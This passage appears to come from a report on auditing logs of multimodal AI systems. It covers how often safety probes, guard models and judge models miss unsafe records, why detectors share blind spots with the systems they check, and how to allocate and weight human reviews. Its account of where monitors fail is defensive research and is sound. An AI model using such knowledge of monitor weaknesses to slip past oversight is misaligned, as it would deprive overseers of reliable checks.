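The same study tested probes as screening tools on VSCBench and MSSBench. The probes used only image activations because the request added almost nothing on these benchmarks. The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on one set of photographs and measured results on another. They compared these probes with a second pass, in which the model runs again with safety instructions and a probe reads the new activations. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the second pass took 96 milliseconds per record, compared with 0.23 milliseconds for the first probe.

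| Model and benchmark | Probe recall | Probe false positive rate | Second-pass recall | Second-pass false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% | 3.0% | 52.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% | 6.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% |

The false positive rates stayed fairly close to the target, but most of the detectors missed more than half of the unsafe records. The Qwen3-VL-8B probe had a recall of 29.9% on MSSBench. An earlier data split had made its recall appear to be 88.0% because many of the same photographs were in both the training and test sets. An auditor who relies on a published recall figure should find out how the detector's developers divided the data.

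Moving a probe to the other benchmark made its old threshold unreliable and weakened its ability to rank harmful records above harmless ones. With the old threshold, it wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 79.5% of harmless records. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought that rate back to between 4% and 5%, but average recall was then only 6% to 14%, when a score unrelated to harm would catch about 5%. An auditor can detect the threshold problem without labels because almost every record in a deployment log is harmless, so the share of records flagged nearly equals the false positive rate. The number of flags does not reveal the ranking problem.

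A model can also encode an image correctly and then not use the relevant part. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region each question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. These probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the samples across six models and three perception benchmarks. On 83 of these samples, a probe on each model's image encoder could tell the blurred picture from the original 72% to 79% of the time, yet the model's preferred word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

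A guard or judge built on such a model could miss a hazard that its encoder had captured. But the test questions were about visible objects and shapes, and lower sensitivity to blurring did not always mean more errors. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 15% of the samples where blurring had the least effect and 25% of those where it had the most.

### Missing information and missing categories

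No detector can distinguish two events that leave identical records in the log. For example, a computer-use agent's log may show that it deleted a folder but not whether a backup existed. A detector reading that log can't tell whether the deletion was a nuisance or permanently destroyed the user's tax records.

Sampling a video discards information in a similar way. Sixteen frames spread evenly over a two-minute clip are 7.5 seconds apart, so an event that lasts one second falls between frames about 87% of the time. Zhu and colleagues point out that guards that judge frames one at a time also lose the order of events. A repair video of someone switching off the power before opening a socket can contain the same still frames as one where they open the socket first. Transcribing speech removes tone and background noise. A voice assistant that reads out a condolence message in a mocking voice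 produces the same transcript as one that reads it kindly.

Checking a model's own description of a picture instead of the picture itself is also risky. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine well-known film posters from memory, first as images and separately as written descriptions. The descriptions failed 45% of the points on a checklist, and the images failed about 6%. One description gave Harry Potter a wand where the poster has a sword. The model wrote the descriptions without seeing any picture, so the result applies to checks that ask a generator what it is going to draw. A separate model that looks at the finished picture may do better.

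Other failures are fully visible in the log but fall outside the detector's categories. The misread medicine label involves no nudity, violence or threat, so a content guard is unlikely to flag it. Zhu and colleagues note that specialised video detectors mostly target physical events such as fights and explosions. General guards also perform unevenly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 8 on UCF-Crime, a set of crime videos, and 77 on VA-SafetyBench, where a written request accompanies each video. Its average for video is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the harm a particular audit targets.

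### Errors shared with the audited system

A detector may also make the same mistakes as the system it is checking. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) traced errors in image generators to CLIP, which many of the generators used to encode prompts. Their program searched collections of captions for pairs that CLIP embedded almost identically but a text-only model did not. If two captions with different meanings produce the same output, that output must be wrong for at least one of them, so the search needed no labels.

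GPT-4 then sorted the closest pairs into 14 patterns, such as ignoring negation or confusing "a few books" with "many books". When the researchers generated new pairs from these patterns, five image generators made errors on 80.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for pairs from a baseline method. If an auditor uses CLIP to check whether each picture matches its prompt, a picture of a shelf with three books would probably pass as "a shelf with many books", because CLIP shares the generator's confusion.

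Later work suggests that models can share weaknesses without sharing an encoder. In Zhang's blurring experiment, the six models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.51 within model families and 0.37 between families, some of which use different image encoders. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining. Another possible reason is that some questions are easier to answer without the blurred region.

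For language models acting as judges, the overlap in errors is well documented. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judge models the same text items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent judges:

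effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where k is the number of judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict carried much less evidence than ten separate votes would. In robotics, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a guardrail and the robot it monitors may both rest on models with overlapping training data. It does not measure how often they fail together.

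### Why a second detector may help little

Adding another detector and reviewing whatever either one flags seems an obvious remedy. Suppose each has a recall of 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss a given failure with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and together they catch 96%. If they miss exactly the same failures, they still catch 80%. Between these extremes, with m for the miss rate of each detector and φ for the correlation between their misses,

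combined recall = 1 − m² − φ × m × (1 − m).

If φ is 0.39, as it was among the nine judges, combined recall is about 90%. About 103 failures in the example log then go undetected, compared with 40 if the detectors' misses were independent and 200 if they overlapped completely. The 0.39 comes from text, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

In the combined-concepts study, adding a second moderation method did help. NSFW-T had a recall of 83.07% and Q16 had 52.93%, while the two together had 92.10%. Independent misses would give a combined recall of 92.03%, so the misses overlapped no more than chance would predict, possibly because one method checks the prompt and the other checks the image. Combining them did not remove NSFW-T's false alarms.

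A second detector can also fail to help because it adds false alarms. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues combined the SmolVLM2-2.2B probe with the second pass, flagging a record if either did, and kept the overall false positive target at 5%. On VSCBench, recall fell from 34.9% for the probe alone to 20.6% for the pair. Each detector needs a stricter threshold when two share one false positive limit, and the extra failures caught by the weaker detector did not make up for those the stronger one then missed.

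Averaging scores is an alternative to combining flags. Barrios and Barrios averaged the scores of two small models and gained 0.038 in AUROC over the better of the two on MSSBench chat. But when they corrected for having chosen this pair from many, the average gain over three benchmarks was 0.005, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041.

### What joint training gains

Training a guard on several modalities together reduces some of these blind spots. GuardReasoner-Omni had F1 scores of 90 and 96 on the video benchmarks UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, compared with 76 and 86 for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard for text and images. But GuardReasoner-Omni's training data included data from both benchmarks. On FVC, a video benchmark it was not trained on, the gain was smaller, from 63 to 69.

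The improvement on images was larger, from 76 to 92, but it is hard to interpret because a guard could do well on two of the image benchmarks, VLGuard and HoliSafe, without combining the picture with the request. On VLGuard, which also supplied training data, colour statistics alone gave an AUROC of 0.99. On HoliSafe, Barrios and Barrios found that one model reached 0.914 with the image removed.

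Training detectors on the kind of harm they miss gives clearer results. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained two of the low-recall image detectors on half of the team's combined-concept examples. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21% to 91%, and PerspectiveVision's from 25% to 85%, but both had already seen other pictures of the same concept pairs. When the researchers held out half of the pairs entirely, recall on the unfamiliar pairs was 68% for MultiHeaded and 70% for PerspectiveVision, still about three times the original rates. However, MultiHeaded's F1 of 58 implies that about half of its flags on unfamiliar pairs were false alarms.

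## How should reviewers' time be spent to find the most failures?

Reviewing a random half of the flagged records in the example log finds about 400 failures. The auditor may find more with the same number of reviews by working in batches and using the verdicts on each batch to choose the next.

Which records to review depends on the aim. In active learning, the auditor picks the records whose labels will most improve a detector, while in active search, the auditor tries to find as many failures as possible within the review budget. If a detector that is usually right gives a record a 99% chance of being a failure, that record is an excellent choice for active search, even though its label would barely improve the detector. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) distinguishes both from surveying, which estimates the share of records that belong to a class.

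### Selection rules

Let f(x) be the current classifier's estimate of the probability that record x is a failure. The simplest rule for active search is to review the records with the highest f(x) first. The most common rule in active learning is to review the most uncertain records first, meaning those with f(x) closest to 0.5.

Another approach picks the records most unlike those already reviewed, without using f(x). Core-Set repeatedly picks the record farthest from its nearest reviewed neighbour. Discriminative active learning (DAL) trains a second classifier to tell reviewed records from unreviewed ones, then picks the records it most confidently classifies as unreviewed.

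Mixtures are also possible. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, propose a score that favours uncertain records on the failure side of the boundary:

score(x) = 1 − |0.5 − f(x)| if f(x) ≥ 0.5, and score(x) = f(x) otherwise.

The table shows the order in which three rules would review the same four records.

| f(x) | Highest score first | Most uncertain first | Positive-first mixture |
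|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| 0.60 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 0.45 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| 0.02 | 4th | 4th | 4th |

If every f(x) is below 0.5, all three rules give the same order. This can easily happen in an audit. Only 4% of the example detector's flagged records are failures, so accurate probabilities might never reach 0.5. The rules differ when the classifier was trained on a set with a much higher share of failures than the log, which pushes its probabilities up.

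Zaher and colleagues tested the rules on image search. Each search began with one example of the target class and five counterexamples, and a simulated user labelled ten images in each of 25 rounds. On CIFAR100-LT, where the average class made up 1% of the images, the most-uncertain rule found 61% of the target class. Random selection found 3.6%, Core-Set 3.5% and DAL 3.2%. The mixture covered more of the visual variety within each class, reaching 95% of its clusters against 90% for the most-uncertain rule. But on a set of plant photographs whose median class was about 1 image in 10,000, as rare as the failures in the example log, the two were almost level, at 68.4% and 67.8%.

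All these rules treat every review as equally expensive. For a search in which checks take different amounts of time, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, use a classical rule, which is to check next wherever

p × q / c

is highest. Here p is the probability that the fault is there, q is the chance that the check reveals it if it is, and c is the cost. A flagged picture with a 4% chance of being a failure, which a reviewer recognises 90% of the time and examines in one minute, scores 0.036. A computer-use session with a 10% chance, 60% recognition and ten minutes of review scores 0.006, so the picture comes first despite its lower probability.

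Yang and colleagues wrote this rule into the instructions of a large model that searched virtual worlds for planted faults, then trained a small model on its successful searches. Six copies of the small model explored each world, and a large model reviewed their recordings. Together they solved 55.9% of 213 tasks for about $0.70 each, while the large model exploring alone solved 54.9% for $3.23 each. Dividing the work this way made sense because the small model triggered 66% of the faults by itself but recognised only 19% of those it triggered.

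### Looking beyond the next review

Always reviewing the record most likely to be a failure can be a poor plan, because failures often share a cause. Suppose an auditor has 100 reviews left and plenty of flagged records, each with an independent 5% chance of being a failure. The auditor also has 100 sessions in which an agent deleted files using a new version of a file manager. The auditor thinks there is a 3% chance that this version skips the recycle bin, in which case all 100 sessions are failures. Otherwise none are.

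Highest score first never touches the file-manager sessions, and finds 5 failures on average. If the auditor instead spends one review on a file-manager session and follows up only if it is a failure, the expected number is

0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 99 × 0.05 ≈ 7.8.

The first review is less likely to find a failure, but its verdict also settles 99 other records. With only one review left, the auditor should go back to the 5% records. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) derives the general form of this pattern. The last batch should consist of the records most likely to be positive, while earlier batches should be chosen both for that likelihood and for what their verdicts would reveal about the remaining records.

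Finding the exact best plan takes time that grows exponentially with the number of records. Shortcuts have no guarantee either, since *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* proves that a rule that looks one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks slightly further. Much of this theory also assumes that every verdict is correct. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) relaxes the assumption that verdicts come from a single reliable, expensive source, so its setting is closer to an audit that uses both judge models and people.

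### Starting with almost no failures

A classifier's uncertainty does not help reviewers find failures if its training data contained none. This cold-start problem is worst when failures are so rare that reviewers who sample at random find almost none.

A detector trained on other data makes the first failures much easier to find. In the example log, reviewing 250 randomly chosen flagged records should turn up about ten failures, but a classifier trained on those ten may miss the same kinds of failure that the detector misses.

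Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested whether active learning corrects this kind of biased start in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. In their example, using the phrase "birth control" to find news articles about contraception returns articles that lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though the phrase looks like a precise search term.

The harder experiment used social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The starting set held 50 such comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 others. Each rule then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling over ten rounds. The table gives the final classifier's results on new comments, averaged over 25 runs.

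| Rule | Recall, hate speech against Muslims | Recall, hate speech against other religions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% | 13 |
| Most uncertain | 10% | 2% | 6 |
| Core-Set | 30% | 16% | 10 |
| DAL | 53% | 55% | 16 |

The most-uncertain rule did worse than random selection. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the early classifier labelled comments about other religions harmless with high confidence, so the rule rarely picked them and the classifier rarely trained on examples that could correct it. DAL found 101 hateful comments among its 1,000 choices, 94 of them about religions missing from the start. The most-uncertain rule found 69, with roughly 27 about other religions.

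The difference is barely visible in F1. DAL scored 16 and random selection 13, neither significantly below the best rule, although DAL's recall on the missing religions was three times that of random selection. An auditor could not make this recall comparison, because it requires knowing which kinds of failure the starting set lacks.

DAL's success here seems to contradict its failure in image search. A second experiment by Silcock and Löwe, on news articles, suggests a reason. Sports articles were missing at the start, and every active rule ended with a recall of 86% to 91% on them. The most-uncertain rule found 219 target articles, while DAL found only 83. Between 50% and 60% of the articles that the classifier placed in the target class belonged there, compared with about 10% of the comments in the hate-speech experiment. This suggests that a classifier's scores are worth following when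 it already separates the class well, but can otherwise keep returning the search to the same kinds of items. The example detector, at 4% precision, looks more like the hate-speech case. However, two text datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. Core-Set also ignored the classifier's probabilities, yet it did no better than random on the missing religions.

Once an auditor has a few failures, looking at the records most similar to them is an efficient way to find more. In each round of labelling, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, considered only the nearest neighbours of images already labelled, instead of scoring the whole collection. On sets of up to 10 billion images, this reduced the computation needed for selection by up to a factor of 1,000, with recall similar to that of a full search. For an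 audit, the method works best when a failure has many near-copies, such as requests for a politician at a rally that differ only in the politician's name. It works less well for the misread medicine label, which resembles harmless records.

A foundation model's prior knowledge could also replace some of the missing labels. But *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports that earlier work on active learning with such models had not systematically examined rare classes or noisy labels, both of which occur in audits.

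### Rough labels for robots

Rough automatic labels can be used to train an initial detector before anyone reviews anything. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its detector uses the model's activations to score every moment of a run, so that an operator could stop the robot when it starts to fail. Labelling every moment by hand would take a lot of reviewers' time because they would have to watch each run frame by frame.

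The rough labels come from the robot's planned movements. Some models plan up to 50 movements, carry out the first five and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. FailureSpot measures how much the overlapping parts differ and how large the movements are, both across the whole plan and in the part the robot carries out. It smooths and adds these signals, rescales the sum to between 0 and 1, and trains the detector to predict the result. This is weak supervision, which means training on labels that are easy to produce but often wrong.

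People then label a few runs. With p_t as the detector's failure probability at moment t of a run with T moments, the uncertainty of the run is its average entropy:

U = (1/T) × Σ [−p_t ln p_t − (1 − p_t) ln(1 − p_t)].

Entropy is highest at p_t = 0.5. Reviewers label the runs with the highest U, up to 15% of those available (at most 23 in these experiments), and the detector trains again on their labels. The table shows one detector version's AUROC for individual moments on tasks it had not seen, for three robot models.

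| Training | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough labels only | 0.307 | 0.733 | 0.613 |
| Rough labels, then random runs | 0.783 | 0.733 | 0.639 |
| Rough labels, then most uncertain runs | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |

For π0, training on the rough labels alone was worse than guessing, because failing moments usually scored below normal ones. This is probably because the sum counts large, inconsistent movements as signs of failure, whereas π0 tends to fail by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. A few human labels reversed the order of the scores, much as they did for surrogate confidence. Choosing the runs by uncertainty added about 0.12 for the first two models and nothing for OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare.

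These simulated robots failed in 19% to 46% of runs, so even a small set of labelled runs contained failures. In a log with one failure per 10,000 runs, the most uncertain runs could easily all be harmless.

Averaging a detector's uncertainty over a session also hides brief problems. Suppose that in a session of 100 moments, the detector is maximally uncertain about five (p = 0.5) and nearly certain about the rest (p = 0.01). The average entropy is 0.09. A session in which it is slightly uncertain throughout (p = 0.05) averages 0.20, so a reviewer would see that one first. A single click can delete the only copy of a folder, so an auditor of computer-use agents would do better to rank sessions by their few most uncertain moments.

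### What exploration costs in the example log

An auditor who worries about blind spots may want to move some reviews from flagged to unflagged records. Moving 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews has a clear price:

failures given up = 1,000 × 800/20,000 = 40,
failures gained = 1,000 × 200/9,980,000 ≈ 0.02.

The auditor gives up 40 failures for a 2% chance of finding one. (If the flagged records are ranked by a good score, the thousand given up will be the lowest-ranked ones, and the price is somewhat less.)

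Finding one missed failure could lead to others, as in the file-manager example, but not to enough of them to justify the plan. Even in the best case, where all 200 missed failures are alike and finding one leads straight to the rest, the expected gain is about 0.02 × 200 = 4, a tenth of the loss. Random reviews of unflagged records are useful for estimating the failure rate, but they are a very poor way to discover failures.

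Exploration meant to discover failures therefore needs a second signal that can pick out likely ones among the records that the detector scores low. Suppose that a check for mismatches between photographed text and the assistant's answers selects 10,000 unflagged records, which contain 20 of the 200 missed failures. Reviewing 1,000 of these records would find about two failures, a hundred times as many as 1,000 random reviews would. That is still far fewer than 40, but both would be failures that the detector misses.

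The classifier's own uncertainty is a weak second signal, because it comes from the same source as the scores. *Hard to See, Hard to Label* (Prasad, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for hairline defects in thin films. A detector trained on few such defects classifies them as background with high confidence, so selecting the most uncertain cases misses them. Selecting cases by distance may miss them too, because they look so much like background.

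The method, GSAL, combines two other signals: how badly and inconsistently an image-generating model reconstructs each region of a picture, and a bonus for concepts that earlier rounds have rarely selected, at three levels of detail (for example dog, animal and furry). On the Pascal VOC photographs, GSAL had found all six rare classes with 15% of the images labelled, while the most-uncertain rule had found three. Without the concept bonus, GSAL found only three even with 20% labelled. On the film defects the gain was small, with an F1 of 77.0 against 75.6 for the best rival. The labels there recorded only whether a defect was present, so nobody could check whether GSAL had found rarer types of defect.

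An auditor could keep a similar tally of the kinds of request, file and action already reviewed. The tally takes almost no computation, unlike the reconstruction score, but someone has to list the kinds first.

### Correcting a cheap test while searching

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine a score from a quick-to-run proxy, such as a simulator, with an exploration term for robots and self-driving cars. The proxy corresponds to the detector in a log audit, and the slower test of the target system corresponds to a review. However, they choose scenarios, run the target system in them and measure how badly it does, whereas an auditor of a log reads about events that have already happened.

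The method works in rounds:

1. Test the target system in a few random scenarios, and train a predictor that estimates severity from a scenario's description.
2. Rank the scenarios by how much testing them would extend the range already covered, and keep the top ones.
3. Estimate the severity of each by combining the predictor with the proxy, and keep those above the failure threshold.
4. Group these into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch, and choose the scenario nearest the centre of each.
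5. Test the target system in the chosen scenarios, retrain the predictor and return to step 2.

Step 2 groups the tested scenarios into clusters and ranks candidates by the exploration term. This term is high for a candidate that is far from every cluster, or that lies between two and could belong to either.

Step 3 uses a control variate, a standard way to make an average less noisy with the help of a related quantity that is cheap to measure. Around a candidate x, the method takes n nearby scenarios with both a predicted severity ŷ and a proxy score s, and k more with a proxy score only. The estimate is

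μ(x) = mean of ŷ over the n + β × (mean of s over the k − mean of s over the n).

Suppose that the predicted severities average 0.40, and that the proxy scores average 0.30 for those n scenarios and 0.50 for the other k. The n scenarios appear to be unusually mild for the neighbourhood, so with β = 0.5 the estimate rises to 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. The best β is k/(n + k) × Cov(ŷ, s)/Var(s), which is near zero if the proxy and the predictions are unrelated. With ρ as their correlation, the variance becomes

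Var(μ) = Var(ŷ)/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)).

A correlation of 0.5 can remove at most 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 at most about 2%. The correction reduces noise but not bias, so if the predictor wrongly treats a whole kind of scenario as safe, the estimate remains wrong on average.

The proxy helped more where the correlation was stronger. On KITTI, a set of real driving footage, the proxy was a synthetic copy of the same scenes and the correlation was about 0.5. Using the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%, compared with drawing the same number of extra samples from the predictor. The predictor's recall of failures rose from 0.18 to 0.49. On nuPlan, which tests driving software, the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, and 32% of tests found a failure with the proxy, compared with 35% without it. The proxy slightly increased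 the variety of failures on nuPlan, but by no more than the variation between runs.

Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as their baselines, though some of the gains are much smaller. On nuPlan, 32% of their tests found a failure, compared with 27% for BAMS, an earlier method that also uses a proxy, and 21% to 23% for random tests. On a real four-legged robot, 60% of their tests found a failure, compared with 50% for BAMS. At the highest severity, the figures were 20% for their method and 0% for BAMS, from two runs of 30 tests each.

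The method would need some changes to work on a log. More than a fifth of random nuPlan tests found a failure, so the 20 random tests that started each search contained several. In the example log, 20 random records would almost certainly contain none, so the auditor would have to start from flagged records. Reviewers also usually give yes-or-no verdicts instead of severity scores. In a robot-grasping task where the only outcomes were success and failure, the version without the exploration term did about as well as random testing, because it depended on which failures the first ten tests happened to include.

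### Why the number of failures can mislead

An auditor judged by the number of failures found could collect 400 versions of one mistake, even though the last 390 would teach an engineer little. The results below show how Parashar and colleagues' method performed on KITTI when they removed parts of it. Coverage is the average squared distance between the failures found, so higher coverage means more varied failures.

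| Version | Tests that found a failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No clustering within batches | 22% | 1% | 0.58 |
| No exploration term or clustering | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Exploration term only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Of the four versions, the one with neither exploration nor clustering found the most failures, but its failures were the most alike and few were severe.

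Average distance is also flawed because it can be high when a search has found only a few separate groups of failures, as Zaher and colleagues point out. If half of the failures are identical and the other half are identical at distance d from them, the average squared distance is d²/2. If the failures are spread evenly along the line between those two points, it is only d²/6, even though they are more varied in the ordinary sense. Zaher and colleagues instead divide the target class into clusters and count how many contain at least one example the search found. This requires knowing every member of the class, which is possible on a benchmark. An auditor knows only the failures already found, but can at least have reviewers record the cause of each one and count the distinct causes.

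A search can also reward variety directly. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives each further find of the same kind less value, so a less probable record of a rare kind can outrank a more probable record of a common one. Suppose m failures of one kind are worth ln(1 + m), and all the flagged failures in the example log are of one kind. Giving up 1,000 flagged reviews lowers the expected number of failures found from 400 to 360, and lowers their value by ln(401) − ln(361) ≈ 0.10. The first failure of a new kind is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69, nearly seven times as much as the 40 failures given up.

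Even under these assumptions, reviewing a thousand random unflagged records gains only 0.02 × 0.69 ≈ 0.014, which does not justify the reviewers' time. It would start to be worthwhile if failures were about eight times as common among the records chosen. Using the mismatch check to select records where failures are a hundred times as common would raise the gain to about 1.

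## How can the failure rate be estimated when review was not random?

When reviewers use a detector to choose records, failures are far more common among the reviewed records than in the whole log. Suppose the auditor of the example log reviews 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged records, each drawn at random within its group. About 200 of the 10,000 reviewed records should be failures, a rate of 2%, while the true failure rate is 0.01%. Doubling the number of reviews in both groups would still give about 2%.

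The share of failures among reviewed records is higher than the true failure rate because failures were more likely to be reviewed. Four in five failures are flagged, compared with only about one in 500 harmless records. A flagged record had a 1 in 4 chance of being reviewed, while an unflagged record had a 1 in 1,996 chance.

### Weighting each verdict

The auditor can undo this by counting each failure in inverse proportion to its sampling probability, the known chance that the auditor would review that record. With π_i as the sampling probability of record i, and y_i equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

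estimated number of failures = sum of y_i / π_i over the reviewed records.

This is inverse-probability weighting. A failure with a 1 in 4 chance of review counts as four, because on average three others like it went unreviewed. Each failure in the log has probability π_i of being reviewed. It adds 1/π_i to the sum if it is reviewed and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly one. Harmless records add nothing. Over many audits, the estimate therefore averages out to the true number of failures. A bad detector makes the estimate vary more but doesn't change that average.

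Every record needs a known, nonzero chance of review, because failures with no chance of review are left out of the estimate. Reviewing the highest-scoring records first gives some records a probability of 1 and all the others 0. An auditor who does this cannot estimate the failure rate unless part of the budget also went to reviewing a random sample of the remaining records.

### Right on average, wrong in each audit

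In the audit with 5,000 reviews of each kind, the flagged half should contain about 200 failures. Each counts four times, for a total of 800. The unflagged half should contain 0.1 failures on average, and each would count 1,996 times.

| Failures found among the unflagged records | Chance | Typical estimate for the whole log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 800 |
| One | 9.1% | 2,796 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 4,792 or more |

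These estimates average 1,000, the true number, but hardly any audit produces an estimate close to it. Nine audits in ten find none of the unflagged failures. In most of the others, one verdict accounts for about 70% of the estimate.

The usual confidence interval makes matters worse because it estimates uncertainty from the variation among verdicts, and all 5,000 verdicts on the unflagged records are "harmless". In a typical audit, the interval would run from about 706 to 894 failures and miss the true number. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty about the unflagged records. Under this rule, 5,000 reviews that find no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 5,000, or about 6,000 failures. The auditor can report about 800 failures among the flagged records and zero to 6,000 among the rest.

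Weighting still gives a more precise estimate than purely random review. The standard deviation of the weighted estimate is about 630 failures, compared with 1,000 failures when 10,000 records are drawn at random from the whole log.

### How strongly to favour suspicious records

Splitting the reviews equally was arbitrary. To find the best split, let p_i be the predicted probability that record i is a failure, and q_i the chance that a single draw picks it. The part of the estimate's variance that depends on the auditor's choice is proportional to

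sum of p_i / q_i over all records.

The q_i must add up to 1, so a higher chance for one record means a lower chance for others. Moving a little probability to record i reduces the sum at a rate of p_i / q_i². When that rate is the same for every record, no further move helps, which gives

q_i ∝ √p_i.

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) proves this rule for yes-or-no outcomes and a calibrated detector, meaning one whose scores match the actual failure rates. A record that is four times as likely as another to be a failure should get twice the chance of review. The square root accounts for uncertainty about whether any one record is a failure. An auditor who knew which records were failures would do best to draw only those.

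In the example log, flagged records are about 2,000 times as likely to be failures as unflagged ones, so a flagged record should be about 45 times as likely to be reviewed. Most of the review budget still goes to unflagged records because there are so many of them.

| Flagged and unflagged reviews | How the auditor chose them | Failures expected | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
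| 20 and 9,980 | Ignoring the detector | 1 | 1,000 |
| 806 and 9,194 | Square root of the failure probability | 32 | 485 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | Equal split | 200 | 630 |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | In proportion to the failure probability | 320 | 1,000 |

The last plan finds 320 times as many failures as the first but estimates their number no better. If the auditor samples in proportion to p_i^a, the variance depends on the sum of p_i^a times the sum of p_i^(1−a), which is unchanged when a is replaced by 1 − a. Sampling in proportion to the probability (a = 1) is therefore as noisy as ignoring the detector (a = 0), and the best value of a is 1/2.

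*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* tested exponents from 0 to 1 on synthetic data. Exponents of 0 and 1 did poorly, and 0.5 was close to the best. The test measured the precision of a set of records chosen to reach a target recall, which is slightly different from estimating a failure rate. According to the paper, the best exponent for selecting such a set may not be exactly 0.5.

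Finding failures and estimating their rate therefore require different allocations of the review budget. The square-root plan uses 92% of its reviews on records that are almost certainly harmless, and an engineer looking for examples to fix would get 32 instead of 400. Its estimate is still imprecise. A 95% margin of error equal to a fifth of the true rate would take about 227,000 reviews, about a quarter of the 960,000 that random sampling needs but still far beyond the budget.

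Some audits grade failures by severity. For these, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive a more general rule, to sample in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. A record's chance of review is then proportional to the severity of its potential failure, but only to the square root of the probability of that failure. Suppose that two records each have a 1% chance of failing, but one failure would be mild (severity 1) and the other grave (severity 10). The square roots are √(0.01 × 1) = 0.1 and √(0.01 × 100) = 1, so the second record should be ten times as likely to be reviewed.

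Marchant and Rubinstein's method also re-estimates the probabilities after each batch of labels. They tested it on seven classifiers of database records, transactions and tweets. In one set of 53,753 pairs of records, about one pair in a thousand referred to the same thing. On this set, random sampling estimated the classifier's F1 with a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely matches. On less imbalanced sets, random sampling was competitive.

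### A minimum chance for every record

Detectors are not perfectly calibrated, and scores that are far too low are the dangerous error. Suppose the detector gives some failures a predicted probability of one in ten billion. Under the square-root rule, each would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of review. The audit would almost certainly miss them all, and if it did catch one, that failure would add 500,000 failures to the estimate.

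The standard protection is to draw part of the sample uniformly. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* draws 90% of its sample by the square-root rule and 10% uniformly. In the example log, 1,000 reviews would be drawn uniformly from the ten million records, so every record would have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of review and no failure found could count as more than 10,000 failures. Each record keeps at least 90% of the chance the square-root rule gave it, so if the detector was well calibrated, the variance rises by at most about 11%. In the paper's tests, raising the uniform share from 10% to 50% made little difference, but using no uniform sampling risked catastrophic errors.

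Another reason for the uniform share, from Marchant and Rubinstein, is that it lets the auditor reuse the labels. An audit that samples heavily by nudity score gives a poor estimate of the rate of bad medical advice, and no valid estimate if some of the relevant records had no chance of review.

The floor on review probability is very unlikely to reveal a blind spot, as is any set of a thousand random reviews. But it keeps the estimate unbiased and limits how much a single failure found by chance can distort it.

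### How much a weighted sample is worth

Uneven weights waste part of a sample, and auditors often measure the waste with Kish's effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of reviews. In the equal split of the example log, half of the 10,000 reviews have a weight of 4 and half have a weight of 1,996, so the effective sample size is about 5,020. For measuring something unrelated to the detector, such as the share of requests in Spanish, these reviews give about as much information as 5,020 random ones.

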